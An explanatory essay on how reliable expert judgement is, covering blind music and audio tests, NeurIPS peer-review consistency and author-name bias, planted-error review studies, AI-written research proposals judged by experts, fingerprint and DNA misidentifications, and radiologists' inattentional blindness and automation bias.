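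The results for sound alone are also odd. Listeners would have picked the winner a third of the time by guessing, but they did worse after hearing six seconds of music. Something in the clips must have drawn them towards the losers, which makes it doubtful that the clips represent what the juries heard.

Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, repeated the experiment with nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips and found the same pattern, but weaker. They then asked people to choose between a winner and a runner-up in different clips, and those who watched silent video did no better than chance. In a third experiment, which paired winners with musicians eliminated in earlier rounds, people did well when they could hear the music and no better than chance when they couldn't.

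| Clips | Guessing | Silent video | Sound only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, professional musicians | 33% | 47% | 26% | 30% |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 33% | 39% | 30% | 36% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner and runner-up | 50% | 51% | 45% | 43% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner and early loser | 50% | 45% | 68% | 64% |
| Vogt and colleagues, matched clips | 33% | 51% | 35% | 38% |

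Mehr and colleagues note that Tsay's clips differed in camera angle, clothing and how much of the performer was visible. Vogt and colleagues removed some of these differences by using clips of violinists playing the same passage, filmed the same way. Their 104 participants again did best with silent video. This makes camera work a less likely explanation, but the experiment covered only four competitions, so one or two winners with a striking stage manner could have made a large difference.

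The size of the gap between the performers probably matters. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) tested this with piano and with Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese stringed instrument. Vogt and colleagues report that silent video was the better guide for closely matched pianists, while sound was better for shamisen players who differed more in quality. The other two combinations of instrument and gap did not produce the differences that Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues had predicted. Still, the overall pattern fits a point made in The Conversation that people may rely on looks when a choice is hard but judge most music by its sound.

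Familiarity with the kind of music may matter too. In *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction...*, Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025) asked 301 people to judge clips of Japanese brass bands. Musicians from other fields did best with silent video, but brass band musicians did not. This is weak evidence that skill at listening to brass bands protected them, because they didn't beat chance with sound either.

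### Do blind tests hide real differences?

Some audio enthusiasts accept that sight influences listeners but think blind tests create a worse problem. John Atkinson argued in Stereophile, a hi-fi magazine, that such tests put listeners under unnatural stress and often miss differences that later prove real. He cited a Swedish test of methods for compressing digital audio, in which 60 experts took part in more than 20,000 trials. They approved two methods for broadcasting. When the audio engineer Bart Locanthi listened to one of them afterwards, he immediately noticed a faint whistle that no one had reported in the tests.

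Atkinson was particularly critical of ABX tests, in which a listener compares two known sources, A and B, with an unknown source X and has to say which of the two X is. He is right that failing a short test proves little. Someone who can't hear any difference will be right half the time, and someone who hears it in one trial out of ten and guesses in the rest will be right 55 per cent of the time. If a test has 16 trials and requires 12 correct answers, the first listener will pass about 4 per cent of the time and the second only about 9 per cent. An experimenter would need roughly 600 trials to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting so small an ability.

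High-resolution audio is a good test of the argument, because any audible advantage it has over a CD must be small. In *Audibility of a CD-Standard A/D/A Loop*, Meyer and Moran (2007) spent over a year comparing high-resolution recordings with the same signal passed through a CD-quality converter. None of their listeners could detect the converter at normal to loud volumes on any of the systems. Listeners could hear its noise only at very high volumes.

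In 2016, Joshua Reiss combined 18 experiments on the same question, with more than 400 participants and 12,500 trials. According to Stereophile's *Hi-Rez Audio Distinguished in Blind Testing*, Reiss found that people had a small but statistically significant ability to tell high-resolution audio apart, and that they were much better at it after extensive training. Some critics suspected that the choice of studies had favoured this result. With that many trials, a success rate of just 51 per cent would be statistically significant if the trials were independent, so the overall finding is compatible with a difference that most people would never notice.

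The effect of training supports part of the audiophiles' case, since a blind test with untrained listeners can miss something that trained ones hear. But Reiss's evidence also came from controlled listening tests, so these can detect small differences with good enough listeners and enough trials. The audiophiles' objection doesn't make sighted listening more trustworthy either. At Harman, people responded more to real differences in sound when they couldn't see the loudspeakers, although those differences were much easier to hear than any between a CD and a high-resolution recording. Locanthi's whistle suggests that informal listening is useful for finding possible faults, which engineers can then check with a measurement or another blind test.

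Alan Sircom, the editor of another hi-fi magazine, defended sighted tests on different grounds in a comment on Olive's article, arguing that people see the audio equipment they choose and use, so a sighted test may better reflect what they will enjoy. Olive agreed that such tests can help a company predict how customers will respond to a product's price and design, but they are a poor way to find out how it sounds.

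### How audio engineers check the listener

Engineers build checks into listening tests to deal with insensitive listeners. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, publishes two widely used sets of rules for such tests, BS.1116 for small flaws in sound and BS.1534, also known as MUSHRA, for more obvious ones. Both require careful control of loudness, because a slightly louder version can seem clearer or fuller even when listeners don't notice that it is louder.

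In a BS.1116 test, the listener hears an original recording, labelled as such, and two unlabelled versions. One is the processed version under test and the other is a hidden reference, an exact copy of the original. The listener grades both from 1 to 5, where 5 means no audible difference from the original. The experimenter then subtracts the hidden reference's grade from the processed version's, so a 5 for the hidden reference and a 4 for the processed version give a difference of −1. A listener who can't hear a difference and guesses will mark down the hidden reference about half the time, so the positive and negative differences will tend to cancel out.

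A hidden reference is a stronger check than the repeated samples in Hodgson's wine test, because the experimenter can tell that someone who repeatedly finds fault with an exact copy of the original is wrong.

In a BS.1534 test, listeners compare several versions of a recording at once and score each from 0 to 100. The versions include a hidden reference and deliberately poor copies called anchors, such as one with everything above 3.5 kilohertz removed, which sounds like an old telephone. The anchors give listeners a common idea of what a low score means. Without them, people who heard only good versions might spread their scores across the whole scale and make small flaws look serious.

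In both methods, listeners train before their scores count, so that they know the recordings and the kinds of flaw they might hear. Experimenters also discard the results of unreliable listeners. The current version of BS.1534 excludes anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15 per cent of the items.

These checks reduce noise, but the remaining listeners can still miss faults. In the Swedish test, expert listeners missed the whistle even though the test was double-blind and used hidden references. Screening also doesn't remove a bias that the listeners share, so the experimenters still have to hide the brand and the price.

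A hidden reference also requires an original for the sound to match. Compressed audio has one, but few people who test a loudspeaker know exactly how a recording sounded in the studio. Olive therefore plays trained listeners several recordings on each loudspeaker. If one recording sounds harsh on every loudspeaker, the harshness probably comes from the recording, but if every recording sounds harsh on only one loudspeaker, it probably comes from that loudspeaker. A violin has no original to match, so a blind test can show which instrument players prefer but can't show that any preference is wrong.

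## Peer reviewers: famous names, planted errors and longer reports

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it usually asks a few researchers in the same field to review it and recommend acceptance or rejection. Like wine judges, these peer reviewers have no answer key. But organisers can send the same paper to separate groups of reviewers, and experimenters can insert mistakes into a paper and count how many the reviewers notice.

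### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS is one of the leading conferences in machine learning, where conference papers often carry more prestige than journal articles. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran its review process, gave about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that completed the experiment, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43, or 26 per cent. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 37.5 per cent.

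By 2021 NeurIPS was receiving more than five times as many submissions, and its chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found that the committees disagreed about 23.0 per cent of the papers, compared with the 35.1 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. The conference's growth had not made its decisions noticeably less consistent.

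Two committees can agree about many papers simply because both reject most submissions. Agreement was lower for accepted papers. When one committee accepted a paper in 2021, the other rejected it 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 77 per cent if they had chosen at random. The agreements also include 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed about 27 per cent of papers, compared with 39 per cent expected by chance. Some of the disagreements, however, concerned papers that a committee had marked as borderline. If these count as agreements, the disagreement rate for all 882 papers falls to 16.0 per cent.

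The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers to highlight at the conference and the other picked 25, but only three appeared on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that accepting fewer papers would make the conference's decisions more arbitrary.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to work out how much of each score reflected the paper and how much reflected the reviewer. They fitted a model in which

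score = quality + reviewer's offset + reviewer's own opinion

Quality means whatever the reviewers of a paper agree on. The offset allows for some reviewers being generally harsher than others, and the last term is a reviewer's private opinion of the paper, which the others don't share. The estimated variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for private opinion. Once the offset is removed, about half the variation in scores is private opinion.

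Even that may overstate how much reviewers agree. If the private opinions are independent, the average scores of two groups of three reviewers should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The observed correlation between the two committees' averages was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence compare it with a prediction of 0.50, but that figure is for a single reviewer on each side. A correlation of 0.55 between groups of three implies only about 0.29 between two individual reviewers. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, and the model's estimate of quality included the resulting agreement.

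Some of this disagreement probably comes from different ideas about what makes a paper good rather than from carelessness. In a survey at the 2021 conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time, even though they knew the work far better than any reviewer could.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked what happened to the 2014 papers over the next seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with lower scores tended to be cited less. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and citations are a crude measure of quality. Still, Hodgson found something similar in wine judges, who were more consistent about the wines they disliked.

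Like wine judges, reviewers can agree because they share a bias. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by counting the references.

### The author's name

NeurIPS uses double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors don't know each other's names. Under single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper. Andrew Tomkins and colleagues compared the two systems at a 2017 conference on web search and data mining. Each of the 500 papers went to two single-blind and two double-blind reviewers, according to *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. *The present and future of peer review* reports that the single-blind reviewers were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and papers from top universities and companies. Both groups judged the same papers, so differences in the papers'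 quality can't explain this. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have questioned the experiment's design and methods.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of a name more directly, using one finance paper written by two researchers at the same university. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both also helped run the experiment. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited more than 3,300 people to review the paper and never showed any of them both names. The researchers had kept the paper off the internet so that nobody could look up who wrote it.

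For the main comparison, the invitation named no author. Reviewers who accepted it then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. The 313 reviewers in these groups made the following recommendations:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

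These differences could easily decide whether the journal published the paper, since it eventually published 93 per cent of the papers it sent back for revision. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate.

An author's fame is some evidence that a paper is good. But an editor who already knows the author's name is asking reviewers about the paper itself. If reviewers raise their ratings because of the author's reputation, and the editor also takes it into account, the reputation counts twice.

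The effect may be unusually large. Huber and colleagues tested only one paper, whose authors differed greatly in fame, and about half the reviewers rejected it when they saw no name, which left plenty of room for opinions to move either way. Other experiments have found less. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found little sign that reviewers of abstracts favoured prestigious institutions. It also describes an experiment in which 899 professors of public health each rated four abstracts. The professors were more likely to recommend one of the abstracts to a colleague when its authors were listed as being from a rich country rather than a poor one, but the results for the other three were inconclusive.

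Inoua might also have lost less in ordinary single-blind review than the table suggests. When the invitation named Inoua, those who agreed to review the paper judged it less harshly than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation, and Inoua's disadvantage relative to fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. Smith's advantage was still large. Smith's name also attracted reviewers. Of those who replied to an invitation naming Smith, 39 per cent accepted, compared with 31 per cent for an anonymous invitation.

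Blinding only works if reviewers can't guess the author. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990) describes a trial at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* in which blinding succeeded for 73 per cent of reviewers. Reviewers today can often search online for an earlier draft, and Huber and colleagues had to prevent this.

### Errors planted in a paper

Reviewers can miss a paper's errors even when they don't know who wrote it. In 1998 Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed how many weaknesses they found. Hiding the names seemed to make reviewers more lenient, roughly halving the odds that they would recommend rejection,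 although that estimate is imprecise.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, formerly the *British Medical Journal*. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major errors of method and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can make the groups unequal from the start.

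Such counts may be too low, because a reviewer can notice an error without mentioning it. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer who had unknowingly taken part in one of the *BMJ*'s tests recalled having listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. This reviewer scored three, because the editors counted only the errors that reviewers reported.

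But that explanation fits only the reviewers who recommended rejection, and in Schroter's experiment they reported more errors than the rest. Over 60 per cent of them identified the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40 per cent of the others. Reviewers who think a paper is publishable have a good reason to list every fault the authors should fix, so many in this group who did not report the biased randomisation had probably missed it.

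Using several reviewers helps in a different way here than it does with scores. Averaging three scores reduces noise, but an editor who reads three reports needs only one of them to mention an error. If reviewers work independently and each finds 2.58 errors out of nine, three of them will together find at most

9 × (1 − (1 − 2.58/9)³)

or about 5.7 on average. They reach that maximum only if all the errors are equally easy to spot. When some are easier than others, the reviewers tend to find the same ones, and the total is lower. A typical panel would therefore miss at least three major errors out of nine.

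Training reviewers has done little to help. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* combined ten trials. In the one that measured error detection, trained reviewers found 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane had little confidence in most of the evidence because the studies were small or left out important details. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes changes in scientific publishing, says in its summary of the original *BMJ* trial that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later and that training made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection.

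Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise make this unsurprising, since reviewers seldom hear about the errors they missed.

### Positive results and padded reviews

Reviewers also look less carefully at some papers than at others. In 2010 Emerson and colleagues found that a positive result made reviewers more likely to accept a paper and less likely to detect its errors.

The higher acceptance rate may be reasonable, because a doctor may have more use for a paper about a treatment that works than for one about a treatment that doesn't. But an error in the method is just as serious whatever the result. If reviewers check less carefully when they like the conclusion, flawed papers with positive results will be more likely to be published than equally flawed papers without them. Hiding the author's name does not prevent this, because the reviewer can still read the result.

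Length can also influence experts. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) studied how people judge peer reviews. They took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and made a longer version of each without adding anything useful, by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract, writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions and turning the form's headings into introductory sentences. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

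They then asked 458 people who had reviewed other papers for the conference, or supervised their review, to judge the short or long version of one of the ten reviews. The evaluators also received the paper. On a seven-point scale, the short versions averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. If one person rated the short version of a review and another rated the long one, the long one would score higher 64 per cent of the time, with ties split evenly. The 124 more senior evaluators, who supervised other reviewers, also gave the padded versions higher scores, though perhaps by a slightly smaller margin.

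Padding raised the ratings most on whether the review covered everything it should, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. It had less effect on ratings of whether the reviewer seemed to understand the paper. Perhaps evaluators judged coverage partly by how full the boxes on the form looked. This shortcut might normally work reasonably well, since Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which accepted articles with longer reviews later received more citations, but it fails when someone adds words without adding content. The evaluators were volunteers and their answers had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully than someone choosing the winner of a reviewing prize.

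The study also looked at how authors judged reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 pairs of reviews in which one recommended accepting a paper, the other recommended rejecting it, and the same author had rated both. The two reviews in each pair were similar in length, and people other than the authors had rated them about equally. The authors rated the favourable reviews 1.41 points higher on average. A conference that rewarded reviewers for pleasing authors would encourage them to write favourable reviews.

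These biases also affect research on peer review, because many trials use ratings of review quality to measure success. In the 1990 trial, blinded reviews averaged 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the others. In 1998, however, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans found that blinding made no important difference to the quality of reviews or to what the reviewers recommended. Goldberg's experiment shows that a modest improvement in ratings, like the one in 1990, doesn't prove that reviews became more useful. Ratings do still carry some information about quality. In an earlier study that Goldberg and colleagues describe, editors tended to give higher ratings to reviews that reported more of the known flaws in a made-up manuscript. Counting the planted errors that reviewers find is a better test, because padding a review does not increase the count.

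### What holds across field experiments

Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (revised in January 2026) examined 52 published experiments run within the real review systems of journals, conferences and funding agencies. Changes to these systems often altered people's behaviour, such as whether they agreed to review or how much effort they made, but had little effect on their basic judgements of the work. Those judgements depended mainly on who the reviewers were and what they knew. Boudreau also concludes that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work, which fits the two NeurIPS experiments.

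The large effect of Smith's name is compatible with the finding that judgements are hard to shift because, as Boudreau notes, evaluations do change with the information that reviewers have in front of them. A Nobel laureate's name on the first page changes what reviewers see in the paper, while a training course or a request to sign the report does not.

Boudreau rejects the view that peer review is highly ineffective, and argues that some disagreement should be expected among specialists who know different things. An expert in statistics and an expert in the relevant disease may each notice problems that the other can't. This is a good reason not to treat all disagreement as noise, but it is a weaker defence against the planted-error studies, in which most reviewers missed most of the problems. Boudreau also acknowledges that field experiments don't measure the true quality of the work,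 so they can't show how often reviewers reach the right decision.

Double-blind review is therefore a good remedy for status bias if reviewers can't identify the author. There is no good evidence that it helps them find errors. It also doesn't stop reviewers from favouring positive results or editors from being impressed by long reports.

### Research proposals written by AI

AI models can now write research proposals that experts take for human work. In December 2025, Baig, Joren and Benton generated 40 proposals with AI, picked the best two by hand, and entered them in a real selection round for a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic. The reviewers did not know that an AI had written any of the proposals, and nobody noticed. One of the two came last and the other came 37th out of 74. *TASTE* (2026), the researchers' later test of AI judgement, attributes the better result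 partly to the model's ability and partly to the reviewers' limited time.

The same researchers compared AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones. Experienced AI safety researchers preferred the AI's proposals about half the time, but they also agreed with one another only about half the time, as often as expected by chance. The even split therefore doesn't show that the proposals were equally good, because judges choosing at random would split about evenly however much the proposals differed in quality.

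For their main test, Baig and colleagues tried to collect more reliable judgements. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, with four researchers assigned to each. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked a pair's preference against the scores of the other pair, who had taken no part in that discussion.

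Agreement across all preferences was 53 per cent before the discussions and 49 per cent afterwards. Among preferences in which the researcher reported strong confidence, it rose from 59 to 68 per cent. Baig and colleagues compare the initial 53 per cent with the final 68 per cent and credit the combination of discussion and confidence. The evidence for discussion alone is weak, because overall agreement did not rise and, with only 65 to 76 comparisons in each group, the rise from 59 to 68 could easily be chance.

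The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with that researcher's choice 77 per cent of the time. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83 per cent. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60 per cent of the time.

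The 77 per cent measures consensus on clear cases, not how often the experts were right, and it would probably be lower for proposals chosen at random. The experts had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this was long enough for a considered opinion.

Recordings of the discussions suggest that more time would have resolved some of the disagreements, but not most. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9 per cent, one did not know about relevant earlier work. The most common causes were different expectations about how well a method would work (23 per cent) and different views on how to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty (21 per cent).

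*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which AI models read a research area's literature up to 2025 and proposed what to study next. Experts judged some of the proposals alongside papers that researchers in the same area published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI's proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in their expected chance of success. A reviewer with ten minutes can judge presentation fairly well but will find it much harder to tell whether the idea would work.

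## Fingerprint examiners, radiologists and judges: context given before the evidence

Researchers have tested how the judgements of fingerprint examiners, radiologists and judges change when they receive other information before or alongside the evidence. They can count fingerprint examiners' mistakes by giving them pairs of prints whose source is known, which nobody can do with a wine judge's score of 91. Radiology often allows the same check, since a biopsy can settle what a scan showed. There is no correct sentence for a shoplifter, but few people would argue that it should depend on a roll of the dice.

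### The Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. The FBI ran one of the prints through its database, which returned 20 candidates, and an examiner concluded that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match and a unit chief agreed. In April the Spanish police said they did not think the prints matched, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May an expert appointed by the court sided with the FBI. The same day, when Mayfield had been in custody for nearly two weeks, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

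The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) found that when the examiners made the match, they did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim or that he had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. They had learned both facts by the time the Spanish police objected. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American washing machine advertisements. The Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's religion and background contributed to the laboratory's reluctance to reconsider, but that overconfidence and the similarity of the prints mattered more.

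Mayfield's own fingerprint was the context that biased the original comparison. The Inspector General's chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* could show this because the examiner had coded seven features of the Madrid print for the database search before seeing any candidate. These features were places where a ridge ends or splits in two. After seeing Mayfield's print, the examiner changed the type or position of five of them, which made them more consistent with it. Daoud's prints later showed that the examiner had coded four of those five correctly the first time.

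Random revisions would have moved some features towards Mayfield's print and others away from it. The examiner also marked five features that Daoud's finger did not have, which raised the number of apparent similarities from 10 to 15. The unit chief had been particularly impressed by a pair of tiny dots, but they appeared in only one of several known prints of the same finger. A whole section of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's, and the examiners attributed this to a second touch, perhaps by another person.

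The other ten similarities were real, or nearly so. The features were arranged in much the same way on both men's fingers, although some were ridge endings on one and splits on the other. The FBI had searched the prints of more than 47 million people with a program designed to find the closest matches, which are also the most misleading ones if the right finger isn't in the database. A fingerprint specialist who had helped investigate complaints of false identifications for 14 years recalled 25 to 30 of them, and all but one had started with a computer search.

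The Inspector General did not find compelling evidence that the FBI's verification procedure had caused the error, partly because the court's expert, Kenneth Moses, was under no pressure to agree with a colleague. But Moses later described having "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he must have known the FBI's conclusion. Even an outsider with no loyalty to the first examiner may expect that examiner to be right.

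### Examiners and their own old cases

Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, used the Madrid error in an experiment on other examiners. One of his collaborators, David Charlton, ran a British police fingerprint laboratory. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Charlton was certain context would make no difference and urged Dror not to waste time on the experiment.

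*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports a test of five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year but did not know when. For each examiner, the researchers found a pair of prints that that examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then showed each examiner their old pair, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for an opinion based only on the prints.

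One examiner again called the pair a match. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

With only five people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of examiners who would change their minds is about 28 to 99 per cent. The study also had no comparison group that saw the old prints again without the story about Madrid. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) provides a rough substitute. The researchers retested 72 examiners after about seven months, with no misleading context, and the examiners repeated 89.1 per cent of their identifications. If each of Dror's examiners had a 10.9 per cent chance of changing a decision anyway, four or more of the five would do so about once in 1,500 such experiments.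 The old pairs may have been harder than average, but ordinary inconsistency is still an unlikely explanation.

However, Ulery's figure undermines one of Dror's arguments. Dror and colleagues wrote that even if they had tested ten times as many examiners and none of the extra ones had changed their minds, roughly 10 per cent would still have been susceptible. The exact figure would be 4 out of 50, or 8 per cent, which is lower than Ulery's figure for the share of identifications that examiners change without any misleading context.

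The context was also unusually strong, since it amounted to telling the examiners the answer. Dror and Charlton (2006) tried weaker hints in *Why Experts Make Errors*. Six examiners each received eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. Half the pairs came with a detail about the case, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed 4 of the 24 decisions that came with such a detail and 2 of the 24 that did not. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Together, the two experiments show that a strong hint can reverse an expert's decision, but not how often the details in an ordinary police file do so.

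### Why the error rate can still be low

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports a test in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. The researchers chose difficult pairs, including close but wrong candidates from searches of an FBI database. In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, the examiners wrongly declared a match six times, a false positive rate of about 0.15 per cent. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of 156 examiners, in which the false positive rate was again well below 1 per cent.

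Examiners made the opposite error far more often. In the 2011 test, they wrongly ruled out 7.5 per cent of the pairs from the same finger, and 85 per cent of examiners did so at least once. Yet 65 per cent said they were unaware of having made such an error since their training. That is plausible, because an examiner who wrongly rules out a suspect seldom hears about it.

Three of Dror's five examiners rejected a true match, and a fourth became more cautious. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence that context makes examiners identify innocent people, and a low false positive rate doesn't contradict its results.

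The large tests also gave examiners no story about the suspect. Context matters most when prints are ambiguous, so it could cause serious harm without changing average accuracy much. Suppose that 2 per cent of non-matching pairs are ambiguous enough for context to affect the decision, and that a strong hint makes examiners call half of those a match. The hint would add about one percentage point to the false positive rate. Examiners would still be right about nearly 99 per cent of non-matching pairs, but they would make roughly eight times as many false identifications as in the 2011 test.

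Some pairs of fingerprints are much harder to judge than average. Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020) reports a study by Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu of a mandatory test for 125 fingerprint agencies. The test included two pairs of very similar prints from different fingers. Of the agencies counted for each pair, 17 out of 107 (15.9 per cent) wrongly declared a match on one, and 27 out of 96 (28.1 per cent) did so on the other.

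Database searches also give examiners many opportunities to make a mistake. If an examiner compares a print with 20 wrong candidates, and each comparison has a 0.15 per cent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 3 per cent. Most candidates are probably easier to rule out than the pairs in the test, so the chance in a typical search should be lower.

In the 2011 test, no two examiners made the same false identification, so a second opinion would have caught all six errors. The verifier must not know the first examiner's conclusion. Ulery and colleagues say laboratories should also send verifiers a mix of identifications and other decisions, because a verifier who receives only identifications can guess the first examiner's decision. Even then, a blind verifier might repeat the mistake more than a quarter of the time on a pair like the harder one in Koehler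 and Liu's study.

It is also unclear how well these error rates apply to real cases. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, accept that examiners can be very accurate, with false positive rates generally below 1 per cent when they are not rushed, tired or exposed to irrelevant information. But they point out that examiners who know they are being tested may be more cautious. Most examiners analyse the crime-scene print, compare it with a known one, evaluate the result and have someone verify it, but this procedure doesn't specify how many features must match or what the verifier may know. An error rate measured across many examiners is therefore not the error rate of any particular method, and a laboratory can't assume that its own method will achieve it.

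### One DNA sample, 17 analysts

DNA evidence has a better reputation than fingerprint evidence, and deserves it when a good sample comes from one person. A mixture of several people's DNA is harder to interpret because the analyst has to decide which parts of the signal belong together.

*Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) describes a retest of DNA mixture data from a gang rape case in the US state of Georgia. One attacker had named other men in return for a shorter sentence, but state law did not allow this testimony without supporting evidence. The original analysts concluded that one of the named men "cannot be excluded" as a source of the DNA. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at another laboratory without telling them about the case. Only one agreed with the original analysts, while twelve excluded the man and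 four found the data inconclusive.

The 17 analysts worked in the same laboratory and followed the same guidelines, so their disagreement is good evidence of low consensus. It is weaker evidence of bias, because Dror and Hampikian did not randomly assign analysts to see the story or not, and the original laboratory may have had different rules for interpreting mixtures. They acknowledge that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from real casework. They also describe an exercise in which laboratories used the same data to calculate how rare a matching DNA profile would be. The answers ranged from about 1 in 435,000 to about 1 in 1,180,000,000,000,000, so reporting a number does not make the judgement objective.

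### What radiologists look for

A radiologist's instructions are also a kind of context. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of 25 untrained people noticed it, and they were far worse at finding nodules.

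Missing a gorilla doesn't harm a patient, and ignoring everything that doesn't look like a nodule may be an efficient way to find nodules. Williams and colleagues (2021) therefore used real disease in *The invisible breast cancer*. They asked 50 radiologists to look for lung nodules in a series of chest scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass about nine centimetres across, and 66 per cent missed the mass. Of another 30 radiologists told to look for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3 per cent missed it. The radiologists who missed the mass could evidently have recognised it, but their instructions had directed their attention elsewhere.

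AI suggestions can now create a more specific expectation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

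| Experience | Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that tested its staff only on those cases would see no benefit from experience. Experience did help when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group then chose the wrong category more than half the time. This tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily is called automation bias.

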